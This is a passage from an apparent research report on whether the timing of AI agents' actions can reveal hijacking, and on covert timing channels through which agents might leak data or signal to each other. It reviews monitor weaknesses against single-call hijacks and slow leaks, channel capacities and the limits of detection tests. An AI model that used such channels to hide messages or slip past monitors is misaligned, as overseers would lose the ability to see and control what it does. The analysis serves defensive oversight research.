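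Changes outside the agent, such as a busier model server, can alter the gaps between its actions much more than hijacking or data theft does. An alarm that compares today's gaps with last week's would have to tolerate those changes, and if it tolerated a busy server, it would also miss a good deal of misbehaviour.

Short attacks are also hard to detect because they contain few gaps between calls. The multi-step attacks that Narayan and colleagues reviewed took four to seven calls, which leaves three to six gaps, too few for a good estimate of the mean, let alone the CV. A detector can pool them with the gaps before the attack, but those earlier gaps, which come from normal work, dilute the change.

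*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary failures. Its detector uses latency and retries among many other measurements. With the same allowance for false alarms, it caught 57 percent of failures in data where episodes typically continued for eight steps after the failure began, and 38 percent where they typically continued for four. When the researchers compared episodes over the same number of steps, the difference nearly disappeared. A hijacked agent that does its damage in one call gives a detector almost no time to gather evidence.

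A slow leak, by contrast, leaves plenty of time for detection but very little evidence on any one day. If an agent makes about 200 calls a day and a leak adds one, the daily count rises by half a percent, whereas a Poisson process with the same average would vary by about 7 percent from day to day. If the leak always goes to the same server, searching for regular contact with that server could help, as it does with malware, though harmless programs that run on timers would again cause false alarms.

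*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, identifies a similar research gap and lists "temporal anomaly detection infrastructure" as a direction for future work. However, the survey uses "temporal" to describe how long an attack takes to unfold (a single reply, a session, several sessions or a gradual drift), not the gaps between actions.

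Chu proposes tamper-evident logs that span many sessions, a statistical baseline for each deployment, and a way to score changes as they happen, which would have to distinguish malicious changes from legitimate adaptation. Current agent frameworks do not maintain such baselines, and none of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that extend across sessions. This supports the view that slow attacks are under-studied, but the survey offers no evidence that timing would reveal them.

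### What detectors with timing features found

An ideal experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without an attack, record real timestamps, and measure how well attacked runs can be distinguished from normal ones using only the gaps between timestamps. The published studies fall short of this in different ways.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for timing, but for a different problem, which is telling whether two sessions belong to the same attacker's campaign. It used information that a shared gateway could record. The pattern of tool use alone had an AUROC of 0.78, the wording of the prompts alone 0.71 and timing alone 0.56. The best combination of the three that the researchers found gave timing a weight of zero.

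Even this low score does not come from gaps alone, because the timing group also included the number of calls and the sizes of the data. The timing was also artificial, since the test software set it using a parameter assigned to each simulated attacker. Park and colleagues caution that their result does not make timing irrelevant everywhere. Real traffic with queues and fallbacks would be noisier, but they suggest it might also contain more information.

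Shavit used the time gaps between tool calls as one of the signals in a detector of hijacked agents. AgentDojo runs contain only three to five calls, so Shavit joined them into sessions of about 51 calls. Each of twelve simulated users had its own mix of tasks and its own timing scale. Over the latest 20 calls, the detector measured which tools the agent used, how varied their inputs were, and the mean, variance and shape of the gap distribution. To simulate a hijack, Shavit replaced one or two tasks in a session with attacked runs, and the detector had to pick out the malicious calls.

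With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless calls, the detector found 7.2 percent of the malicious calls when it compared them with the user's earlier sessions and 11.4 percent when it compared them with the current session. Flagging calls at random would have found 5 percent. The audit against the plan found 76.2 percent at the same false positive rate.

This is good evidence that the behavioural measurements as a whole were weak in this test, but it is very little evidence about timing. Shavit did not test the gaps on their own. The timing scale belonged to the simulated user, and the hijack happened within that user's session, so the malicious calls probably had much the same artificial timing as the harmless ones. If real hijacks slow an agent down or speed it up, these data would not show it. One malicious call also makes up only a twentieth of the 20-call window that the detector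 measures.

Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, expected timing to help detect attacks on agents that generate screens for users, and were surprised when it did not. An attacker might, for example, attach a command to delete an account to a button labelled "View invoice". They extracted 18 measurements from 4,000 synthetic screen descriptions, a quarter of them malicious. Their best classifier, a collection of decision trees, caught 148 of 200 malicious descriptions and flagged 3 of 600 harmless ones. The two timing measurements, the variance of the timestamps and the interval between consecutive descriptions, were the least important of the 18.

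Uddin and Hajira attribute the low ranking to their short sessions, which typically contained one to three descriptions and so at most two intervals. It may matter just as much that they made each malicious description by altering the fields, labels, data sources or layout of a harmless one. None of the five kinds of attack changes when the description is sent, so there may have been no difference in timing to find. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence against using timing to detect attacks in longer, real sessions.

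Other studies use timing terms without measuring the time between actions. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas such as "velocity" and "bursts" from payment fraud, but treats clock times as unavailable and counts turns instead. Its burst score is the share of the last three turns in which the agent used a high-risk tool. An agent that took three such turns in ten seconds would get the same score as one that took them over three days.

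The group of measurements that includes this score did well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.91 on synthetic sessions, compared with 0.96 for all 42 measurements together. Yu and colleagues provide some support for looking at sequences of actions, but none for measuring the time between them. Reading a sensitive file and then emailing a stranger, for example, is suspicious however quickly the agent does it.

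*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) also uses "temporal" to mean the order of steps. Del Rosario trained a language model on security texts and 35,026 synthetic activity records, then asked it to label 30 new records as benign, suspicious or malicious. The model labelled none of them benign. Of the 15 harmless records, it labelled five suspicious and 10 malicious, which is the source of the paper's 66.7 percent false positive rate.

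The model labelled 9 of the 15 real attacks malicious, a slightly smaller share than it did of the harmless records. With only 15 harmless records, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 percent. The model mistook routine report generation for data exfiltration, and a check of disk space for an attempt to exhaust the machine's resources. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90 percent of which concerned attacks. The result is a warning about training a detector mostly on attacks, but it is not direct evidence about the gaps between an agent's actions. The records included timestamps, but Del Rosario did not test whether the model used them.

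Zavrak's comparison of content with metadata did not measure timing. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, a numerical code derived from its inputs and the length of its response, with no timestamps. A detector limited to this metadata had an AUROC of 0.64, while detectors that read the content scored from 0.89 to 0.975. The result shows that these attacks barely changed which tools the agent called, which makes a large change in timing less likely.

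### How many alarms would be right

The fourth premise depends heavily on how rare hijacking is. If π is the share of sessions that are hijacked, the precision is

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Suppose one session in 10,000 is hijacked, and a timing alarm has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. Among 10,000 sessions, it would raise on average 0.9 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 560 would be true. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, the false alarms would take about 42 hours.

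The 90 percent recall is optimistic, since no published timing alarm has come close to it. The rate of one in 10,000 is an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable figure for how often deployed agents are hijacked. The true rate depends heavily on the model and the attack. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o in the AgentDojo records followed the planted instructions in 48 percent of attacked runs. When Shavit tried the same attack on GPT-5.2, it followed them in none of 20 runs. As agents get better at resisting attacks, hijackings become rarer, so a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false.

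The next table applies the formula to published detectors as well. None of them relies on timing alone, and they score different units, so the table compares orders of magnitude and does not rank the detectors.

| Detector | What it scores | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1 in 50 is bad | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed timing alarm | Sessions | 90% | 5% | 27% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
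| Abbasi and colleagues, tool counts and behaviour | Sessions | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, sequence of calls | Sessions | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Uddin and Hajira, all 18 measurements | Screen descriptions | 74% | 0.5% | 75% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Shavit, behaviour within the session | Calls | 11% | 5% | 4.4% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

At an attack rate of one in 50, the detector in the second row would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one, despite its AUROC of 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. Chu similarly complains that security evaluations rarely report how often a defence flags legitimate behaviour.

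Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector monitors. The same detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 percent of those designed to resemble attacks. The timing of a retry storm would probably also resemble an attack, so a company whose agents often run into broken tools could get many more false alarms than the detector's test results suggest.

If one session in 10,000 is hijacked, the assumed timing alarm would need a false positive rate of about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000, for half of its alarms to be right. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take a test of about 33,000 harmless sessions, even if none of them set off the alarm. Del Rosario used 15 harmless records, and Abbasi and colleagues used 825 harmless sessions in their main test.

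Scoring every call increases the burden of false alarms. At a false positive rate of 5 percent per call, a harmless session of 51 calls would produce two or three false alarms on average. If each one interrupts the agent's user, people may quickly stop paying attention. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes, but warns that a detector can lose people's trust within a day if it interrupts their legitimate work.

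### Timing as one feature among several

A weak signal can still be useful when combined with a stronger one. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to judge from the user's request and the agent's actions whether the latest action serves some other goal. With an open model and an attack rate of one in 50, 9.6 percent of its alarms on AgentDojo would be correct. If a timing alarm with the assumed recall of 90 percent and false positive rate of 5 percent also went off, the chance of a real hijack would rise to about 66 percent, because a hijacked session would be 18 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger the timing alarm.

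Shavit's behavioural detector gives a more realistic idea of how strong such a signal would be. It flagged 11.4 percent of malicious calls and 5 percent of harmless ones, so a malicious call was about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged. An alarm that weak would raise the chance only from 9.6 to about 19 percent. This could help an analyst decide which cases to open first, but it would rarely be enough to resolve one.

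Both calculations assume that the two alarms make mistakes independently, but a retry storm could easily set off both. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models investigating computer attacks often flagged harmless activity, apparently because they were highly sensitive to unusual names and large volumes of events. When a model and a timing alarm both react to the same flood of calls, their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack.

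Adding features does not always improve a detector. Shavit added scores from the plan audit to the behavioural detector that used earlier sessions. This improved its detection of hijacked calls, but its recall for sessions taken over by another person fell from 24 to 20 percent. The scores contained no useful information about who was giving the instructions.

A combined detector may also learn quirks of its training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. All performed about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Some had relied heavily on the length of tool results, which were shorter in AgentDrift's attacked sessions but slightly longer in AgentDojo's. Models take more time to read longer results, so gaps could mislead a detector in the same way. Since gaps also depend on the server and the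 harness, a timing feature would probably transfer even less well.

AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It works from what the agent is doing and what the user asked for, and the meaning of this information changes little from one deployment to another.

An unusual rhythm alone is therefore too weak to justify stopping an agent or concluding that someone has hijacked it, but it could justify a quick automatic check. Shavit used a reasoning model to review calls that the plan audit had flagged, and the median review took 3.6 seconds. At that speed, a model could review the 500 false alarms in half an hour. However, the check could catch only hijacks that had set off the timing alarm, which excludes most single malicious calls and slow leaks.

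An overseer who can read the calls has little reason to accept that restriction. Shavit's audit makes one request to a language model per task, then takes about six microseconds to check each call against the plan, so it can check every call, whatever its timing. Timing is more useful to an overseer who cannot read the calls or who wants to catch a runaway loop early, though a simple limit on the number of calls may catch loops just as well.

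## What a covert timing channel is and how much it can carry

A hijacked agent that uploads a folder makes extra calls that an overseer can count, but an agent that signals through the timing of its ordinary calls might not make any extra calls. Computer scientists have studied this kind of channel since the early 1970s. They have calculated how fast some simple versions can carry information and tested ways to detect them.

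### Lampson's confinement problem

In the 1970s, people often shared large computers, and a customer's data might pass through a program someone else had written. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could stop that program from passing the data on to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program out of the customer's other files, but it still needs the data it works on. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike poor work, usually leaves no evidence in the program's output. A user who gives data to an AI agent is in much the same position.

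Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program might use storage, such as a temporary file that the program's owner can read. It might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Or it might use a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as its effect on the system's load. When one program uses the machine heavily, others slow down, and somebody could measure the slowdown. Lampson noted that any effect greater than zero can carry information reliably, although the rate may be very low.

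A program that never calls any other program cannot leak in these ways, but Lampson considered a ban on calls impractical. It would be even less practical for an agent, whose work consists largely of calls. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels.

The meaning of the term has since widened. The US Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and made it a departmental standard in December 1985. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any channel that a program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. This definition includes many of the storage leaks that Lampson had kept separate.

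Whether a channel is covert under this definition depends on the rules in force. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, compares a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with one that allows messages in one direction. A flow that is covert under the first policy may be legal under the second. Gligor also argues that covert channels are irrelevant where a program can already release the data through ordinary requests. An AI agent that can e-mail anyone, for instance, has little need to signal through the timing of its actions.

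### Covert channels, side channels and steganography

Three questions separate a covert channel from its neighbours.

| | Does the sender intend to communicate? | Is a receiver prepared? | What carries the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel | Yes | Yes, and the receiver knows how to read the signal | Something not meant to carry messages, such as the times of requests |
| Side channel | No | Perhaps, but without the sender's cooperation | A by-product of the sender's work, such as its duration or the size of its packets |
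| Steganography | Yes | Yes, and the receiver knows where to look | The content of a message that the sender is allowed to send |

The usual illustration of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Small describes in *IP Covert Timing Channels*. Two prisoners are allowed to communicate, but a warden watches everything and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of an escape plan, so they must hide the plan inside messages that look innocent. In a covert channel, by contrast, there may be no permitted message to hide the information in.

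The Orange Book divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read. In a timing channel, one program changes how it uses the system's resources, and another detects the resulting change in response time. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls learning about storage channels at the research organisation MITRE, just after proving mathematically that the core of an operating system satisfied its security model. The designer then explained that one program could still signal to another by using up the disk quota, which the proof had not ruled out.

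Some covert channels can be described as either storage or timing channels. Millen mentions one based on the position of a disk's arm. The times of an agent's calls are also hard to classify, because the harness writes them to a log that somebody can read days later. In this report, a timing channel is any channel that encodes information in when events happen, whether the receiver measures the times directly or reads them in a log.

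Suppose every step of an agent takes twice as long as usual because its model server is busy. An observer can learn something about the server's load, but the agent is not sending anything, so this is a side channel. If another customer were loading the server on purpose for the observer to notice, it would be a covert channel with that customer as the sender. The agent's timestamps could be identical in both cases.

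An agent's delays can also depend on secret data without any intention to reveal it. An agent that summarises medical records will probably take longer over patients with long histories, so an observer could use the gaps between its actions to guess who has been seriously ill. This too is a side channel. Intention is harder to judge if the delays result from training. Suppose that training had rewarded a group of agents for results they could achieve only by responding to one another's pauses. The pauses would persist because they conveyed information, even if no agent had anything like a plan. It seems reasonable to call this a covert channel if the pattern would disappear under training in which no other agent could respond to it. Checking this would require a second round of training, so a log of the agents' actions would not be enough.

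A leak is harder to classify when a website is built to draw out an agent's private task. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a site can infer the task from the agent's choices, with timing the least accurate of six signals. The paper calls this leak a "behavioral covert channel". The site is prepared to receive the information, but the agent does not intend to send it, so the leak is a side channel under the definitions above.

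Other researchers define covert channels differently. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, uses "covert channel" only for data hidden in a message's content. Metere classifies message timing as a side channel, even when an attacker has taken control of the agent and chooses the timing deliberately. The same kind of channel may therefore have different names in different papers.

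Whether a leak is intentional matters in practice because only a deliberate sender can adapt to countermeasures. It matters less for estimating the worst possible leak, because a channel's capacity is calculated for the best possible sender and so also limits what can leak by accident.

### Capacity

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with as few errors as desired. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, define it for timing. If a receiver can reliably tell apart M patterns of timing that take T seconds on average, the rate is

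rate = log₂ M / T bits per second,

and the capacity is the highest such rate that any scheme can approach when it has plenty of time. For example, 1,024 distinguishable patterns that each last 100 seconds carry 10 bits in 100 seconds, or 0.1 bit per second.

Random delay causes errors, which lower the capacity without necessarily reducing it to zero. In the simplest textbook case, each signal is a 0 or a 1, and the receiver independently misreads a share ε of them. The capacity per signal is then

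C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε).

A receiver who misreads 5 percent of the signals can get 0.71 bits from each one, and a receiver who misreads 25 percent can get 0.19. At 45 percent, barely better than guessing, the capacity is 0.007 bits, so one bit takes about 140 signals. Lampson's remark about small effects rests on this kind of result. Almost any amount of noise leaves the channel some capacity, but it may be too slow to matter.

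### How fast is too fast

The Orange Book classifies a covert channel's rate as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate and a system that leaked as fast as a terminal could hardly be called secure. It considers less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

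| Rate | Guidance in the Orange Book | Data in a day | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit per second | Above this, be able to audit the channel where possible | 1.1 kB | 43 minutes |
| 1 bit per second | Below this, acceptable in most settings | 10.8 kB | 4.3 minutes |
| 100 bits per second | Above this, too high for a secure system | 1.1 MB | 2.6 seconds |

These thresholds were compromises, because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for its legitimate users too. The Defense Department accepted that some slow channels would be too expensive to remove. Millen later observed that few of the teletypes behind the 100-bit figure were still around, and that some hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. But Millen also asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at even 1 bit per second, a rate that would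 leak the whole key in about eight and a half minutes.

The harm therefore depends on what the bits convey. At 0.1 bit per second, an agent would need about two and a half years to send a megabyte of documents, but it could send a password in minutes. A signal to begin something that two agents had already arranged could take a single bit. A rate limit offers little protection against such a signal because, as Metere points out, an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or not sending it.

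Total capacity also grows with the number of agents. If a company runs a thousand copies of an agent and each leaks 0.1 bit per second, together they leak 100 bits per second. That total reaches the highest threshold in the table, even though each copy is only at the lowest.

There is little public evidence of how often anyone has used covert channels. Millen writes that an attacker at the time had to plant a malicious program that could find sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period, while a second program ran alongside to receive it. He also recounts that someone at a workshop asked Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, whether any malicious party had tried this, and Morris answered only "Yes." An AI agent could make it easier to find sensitive data, because it can already search through files and recognise what is valuable in them.

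### The capacity of a queue

Much of the delay between an agent's decision and its visible effect comes from servers. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, worked out how much timing information can survive a simple one. The sender chooses when to submit requests that are all identical. Each request waits for those ahead of it and then takes a random time to process, and the receiver sees only when it leaves. If request i arrives at time aᵢ, waits for wᵢ seconds and takes sᵢ seconds to process, it leaves at

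dᵢ = aᵢ + wᵢ + sᵢ.

Suppose that the processing times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare, and that the server averages m requests per second when busy. Anantharam and Verdú proved that the capacity is then

C = m / e nats per second,

where e is about 2.718. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so the capacity is about 0.53 × m bits per second. A server that takes one second per request on average can carry 0.53 bits per second through timing alone. That is 5.7 kB a day, or a 256-bit key in eight minutes.

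A related formula helps to explain the result. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* gives the capacity when requests arrive at an average rate of r per second:

C(r) = r × ln(m / r) nats per second.

If m is 1, a sender can convey at most 0.53 bits per second, by submitting about one request every 2.7 seconds. At one request every ten seconds, the limit is 0.33 bits per second because there are few requests to carry information. At nine requests every ten seconds, it is only 0.14 because the queue is rarely empty, so the server rather than the sender sets the pace at which most requests leave.

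Anantharam and Verdú showed that any distribution of processing times allows at least as much information through as an exponential distribution with the same average. For a server whose times are not exponential, a sender can therefore always approach a rate of m/e, but the true capacity may be higher, so m/e is not a safety limit. If every request took exactly one second, the server would add no uncertainty, and only the precision of the clocks would limit the channel.

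In *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú (2000) found that a sender can still approach this minimum of m/e when the processing times depend on one another, provided that their overall statistical pattern stays the same over time. The receiver does not need to know their distribution.

### Why agents differ from the queue

The theorem assumes a single server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival, with no requests from anyone else. Model servers work on many users' requests at once, so other users' prompts affect the delay. The load also changes over the day, so the statistical pattern of the delays changes too. Both effects probably make the timing harder to read, although nobody in this literature has calculated by how much.

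The theorem also assumes the sender can submit a request at any moment. An agent cannot act while its model is still generating a reply, and it has only limited control over how long that takes. An agent should therefore be a worse sender than the one in the theorem.

Feedback could raise the channel's capacity, because the harness returns the result of each tool call and an agent may be able to tell roughly when the call finished. Anantharam and Verdú proved that this knowledge does not raise the capacity when processing times are exponentially distributed, but Aptel and Tchamkerten proved that it does for some other distributions, such as the uniform distribution between zero and one second.

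In the traces of Zhu and colleagues, the median reply took 5.7 seconds and one in ten took more than 22.2 seconds. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a mean of 8.2 seconds and put one in ten above 18.9 seconds, fairly close to the measured figure. As a rough guide, a queue with exponential service times and that mean could carry about 0.065 bits per second, or 0.7 kB a day, and would need 66 minutes to pass a 256-bit key. This is an illustration, not a limit on real agents, because the model partly determines how long a reply takes, so that time is not just noise added by the server.

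The requests in the theorem are identical, but an agent's calls have contents, which can also carry information. If an agent could plausibly open any of 16 files, its choice of file could carry four bits in one call. Sending four bits through timing would take about a minute in the queue just described. Timing is therefore a poor channel for an agent whose calls nobody inspects. It matters more when an overseer checks or rewrites the contents, or when the receiver can see only encrypted traffic.

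### Tests for a hidden signal

An observer who suspects a timing channel can check whether the gaps between events look like those in ordinary traffic. In 2004 Cabuk, Brodley and Shields proposed a test based on regularity. The variability of ordinary traffic changes from one period to the next, but a sender who follows a fixed scheme tends to keep it steady. The test divides a record into windows, calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each, and then calculates

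regularity = SD of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ over all pairs of windows with i before j.

If three windows have standard deviations of 2, 8 and 3 seconds, the relative differences are 3, 0.5 and 0.63, and the score is 1.15. If the standard deviations are 4.0, 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, the score is about 0.02, and a low score is a reason for suspicion.

*An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) introduced a different method, which uses two tests based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first test examines the spread of the gaps by sorting them into many ranges, chosen so that ordinary gaps fall into each range equally often. A sample that fills the ranges unevenly has lower entropy and looks suspicious. The second test, conditional entropy, examines the order of the gaps. It sorts them into just five ranges and estimates how hard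 it is to predict the next range from the ones before it.

They tried these methods on four channels described in earlier work, using samples of 2,000 packets. They compared them with the regularity test and with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test that measures the largest difference between two distributions. They set each threshold so that about 1 percent of ordinary samples would raise a false alarm. The table gives the share of covert samples that each test detected.

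| Type of channel | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Regularity | Entropy | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without imitation | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates the spread of ordinary gaps | 1% | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Imitates the spread and some changes over time | 3% | 2% | 55% | 95% |
| Adds slight delays to a person's typing | 3% | 3% | 100% | 4% |

The regularity test did badly because ordinary traffic varies so much. Web traffic had an average regularity score of 35.7 with a standard deviation of 36.6, so some harmless samples scored very low. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging them also let many covert samples through.

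The conditional entropy test detected some signals because they were too random. With five ranges, the highest possible score is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Ordinary web traffic averaged 1.96, because each gap partly predicts the next. The channel that imitated only the spread of the gaps averaged 2.22, because its gaps lacked this connection. The more elaborate imitation averaged 1.16, so it was more predictable than real traffic. An observer therefore has to look for both unusually high and unusually low scores.

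None of the four tests found every channel. The typing channel raised the average gap only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds. This moved too few gaps from one of the five ranges to another for the conditional entropy test to detect the channel. The entropy test uses much finer ranges and detected it every time. Gianvecchio and Wang conclude that the two entropy tests together can detect all four channels.

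Using both tests together would raise more false alarms than the target suggests. Someone who does not know what kind of channel to expect has to check for high and low scores on each test. On web traffic, three of these four checks each flagged 1 percent of ordinary samples and the fourth flagged none, so together they would flag between 1 and 3 percent. There were only 100 ordinary samples, so 1 percent was a single sample, and the true rate for any one check could be around 5 percent. As with hijacking alarms, most of these alarms would be false if covert signals are rare.

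Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) proposed another way to find a timing channel, by measuring how close a source comes to the channel's capacity. The timing of ordinary traffic presumably isn't chosen to carry information efficiently, so a source near capacity would stand out. A sender who stayed well below capacity would presumably be harder to find this way.

### How much data the tests need

The simple channel was easy to detect with 500 gaps. Detecting the channel that imitated the spread of ordinary gaps took about 1,000, and detecting the other two took close to 2,000 or more. With only 500 gaps, the conditional entropy test detected 27 percent of the samples from the more elaborate imitation.

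Agents produce few gaps per session. The median for Claude Code and Codex is 24, and at that rate 2,000 gaps would take about 83 sessions. An analyst would have to pool sessions with different tasks, users and server loads, and those differences could hide a signal or look like one. A record of network traffic contains many more events than the agent's own log, but the machinery, rather than the agent, sets much of their timing.

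A covert channel can leak information while a detector is still collecting the data it needs. At one bit per gap, a channel would pass 2,000 bits over 2,000 gaps, enough for seven 256-bit keys. Gianvecchio and Wang note that the sample size determines how much a channel can transmit before anyone detects it. Their results come from web and remote-login traffic, and detecting a channel in an agent's timing could take more data or less.

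### The square-root law

These experiments show what particular tests can find, while Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*, studied what any test could find. In their model, a sender, Alice, adds her own packets to someone else's traffic, which follows a Poisson process. A warden, Willie, sees when the packets pass but not what they contain. They proved that the number of packets Alice can add without detection grows only with the square root of the number of ordinary packets. If she adds more, Willie will detect her with high probability.

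Random variation grows more slowly than traffic. A Poisson process that produces 10,000 events on average has a standard deviation of 100, so 50 extra events are easy to miss and 1,000 are obvious. At an average of a million events, the standard deviation is 1,000. Traffic has grown a hundredfold, but the number of extra events that chance could explain has grown only tenfold. The share of traffic that can safely be covert therefore falls towards zero over a long enough period.

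This favours an overseer who keeps long records, but the records may have to cover a very long period. In the earlier example, an agent makes 200 calls a day and leaks data through one extra call each day. After n days, the excess is n calls and the standard deviation is √(200n), so the excess reaches three standard deviations only after 1,800 days, or about five years. With ten extra calls a day, it takes 18 days. Both figures assume that the overseer knows the normal rate exactly and that it never changes, which is unrealistic for most agents.

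The law applies to added events and not to all timing channels. Soltani and colleagues also considered a sender who delays existing packets instead of adding any. The receiver sees these packets only after they have passed through a queue with exponential processing times. In this case the amount of information that can pass undetected grows in proportion to time, not to its square root. *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016) sets out the two results together. For ordinary traffic at an average rate of λ packets per second over T seconds, the covert amounts grow as

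added packets: √(λT)

bits carried by delays: λT.

If the ordinary traffic quadruples, a sender can safely add twice as many packets, while delays can carry four times as much information. So a long record does not guarantee that an overseer will eventually find a signal in the delays. Both results assume that ordinary packets follow a Poisson process, in which each gap is independent of the one before. Gianvecchio and Wang likewise cite a proof that undetectable timing channels are possible in theory when the ordinary gaps are independent and all follow the same distribution.

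The gaps between an agent's actions are unlikely to be independent, since its calls often come in batches and a long pause can slow the next step. An observer can test for these dependencies, much as in the web traffic, but only with an up-to-date record of the agent's normal timing.

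## Whether agents could signal to each other by timing

Two agents could use a timing channel only if several conditions held at once. The sender would have to control when it acts, the receiver would have to see when the sender acted, and both would have to interpret the timing the same way. The signal would have to survive the ordinary delays of servers and tools, and an overseer would have to miss it. Timing would also have to have some advantage over hiding a message in text, since text can carry far more information. Researchers have tested most of these conditions separately, usually for other reasons, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

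### Whether language models can tell the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it can work out how much time has passed only from its context, such as timestamps or the output of a command that prints the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to repeat a tool call. For example, an agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should probably look it up again, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth.

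The researchers generated 1,864 conversations and made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long wait before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict and scored models so that guessing would get 50 percent. Without timestamps, models did about as well as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. Better prompts helped most models only a little, while further training on the problem looked more promising.

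This test requires a model to work out how long the wait was and to know how quickly that kind of information goes out of date. A model could therefore read the timestamps correctly and still score low. An agent receiving a timing signal would only need to read the times.

Models have also done badly when asked to estimate durations. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Afterwards, their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In tasks with several steps, they were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

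Later in 2026, newer models were much better at estimating how long they had worked when they could see time cues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They asked each agent how long it had spent on 23 tasks it had just finished. With the session history available, Sol's typical error was 7 percent. Without timestamps and other time cues, that grew to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents were wrong by a factor of about 2.6. An agent with a tool that reported the elapsed time was almost exactly right.

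The version without time cues also left out the models' hidden reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short quiz questions, and without those their typical errors were factors of 1.7 and 1.4. Even so, timestamps clearly help a model say how long something took. They help less when the model has to judge what the delay means, as in the test by Cheng and colleagues.

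### Acting at a chosen time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also measured how well agents control their own timing. They took 222 tasks, including programming, web research and exam questions, and added an instruction to work for a set time. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different requested time on each attempt, ranging from one minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. In a separate test, the agents had to forecast how long each task would take them without a time limit.

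| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5 percent of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following the request | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasting | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. Astra was far better at keeping to a requested time but no better at forecasting, so the two skills are separate.

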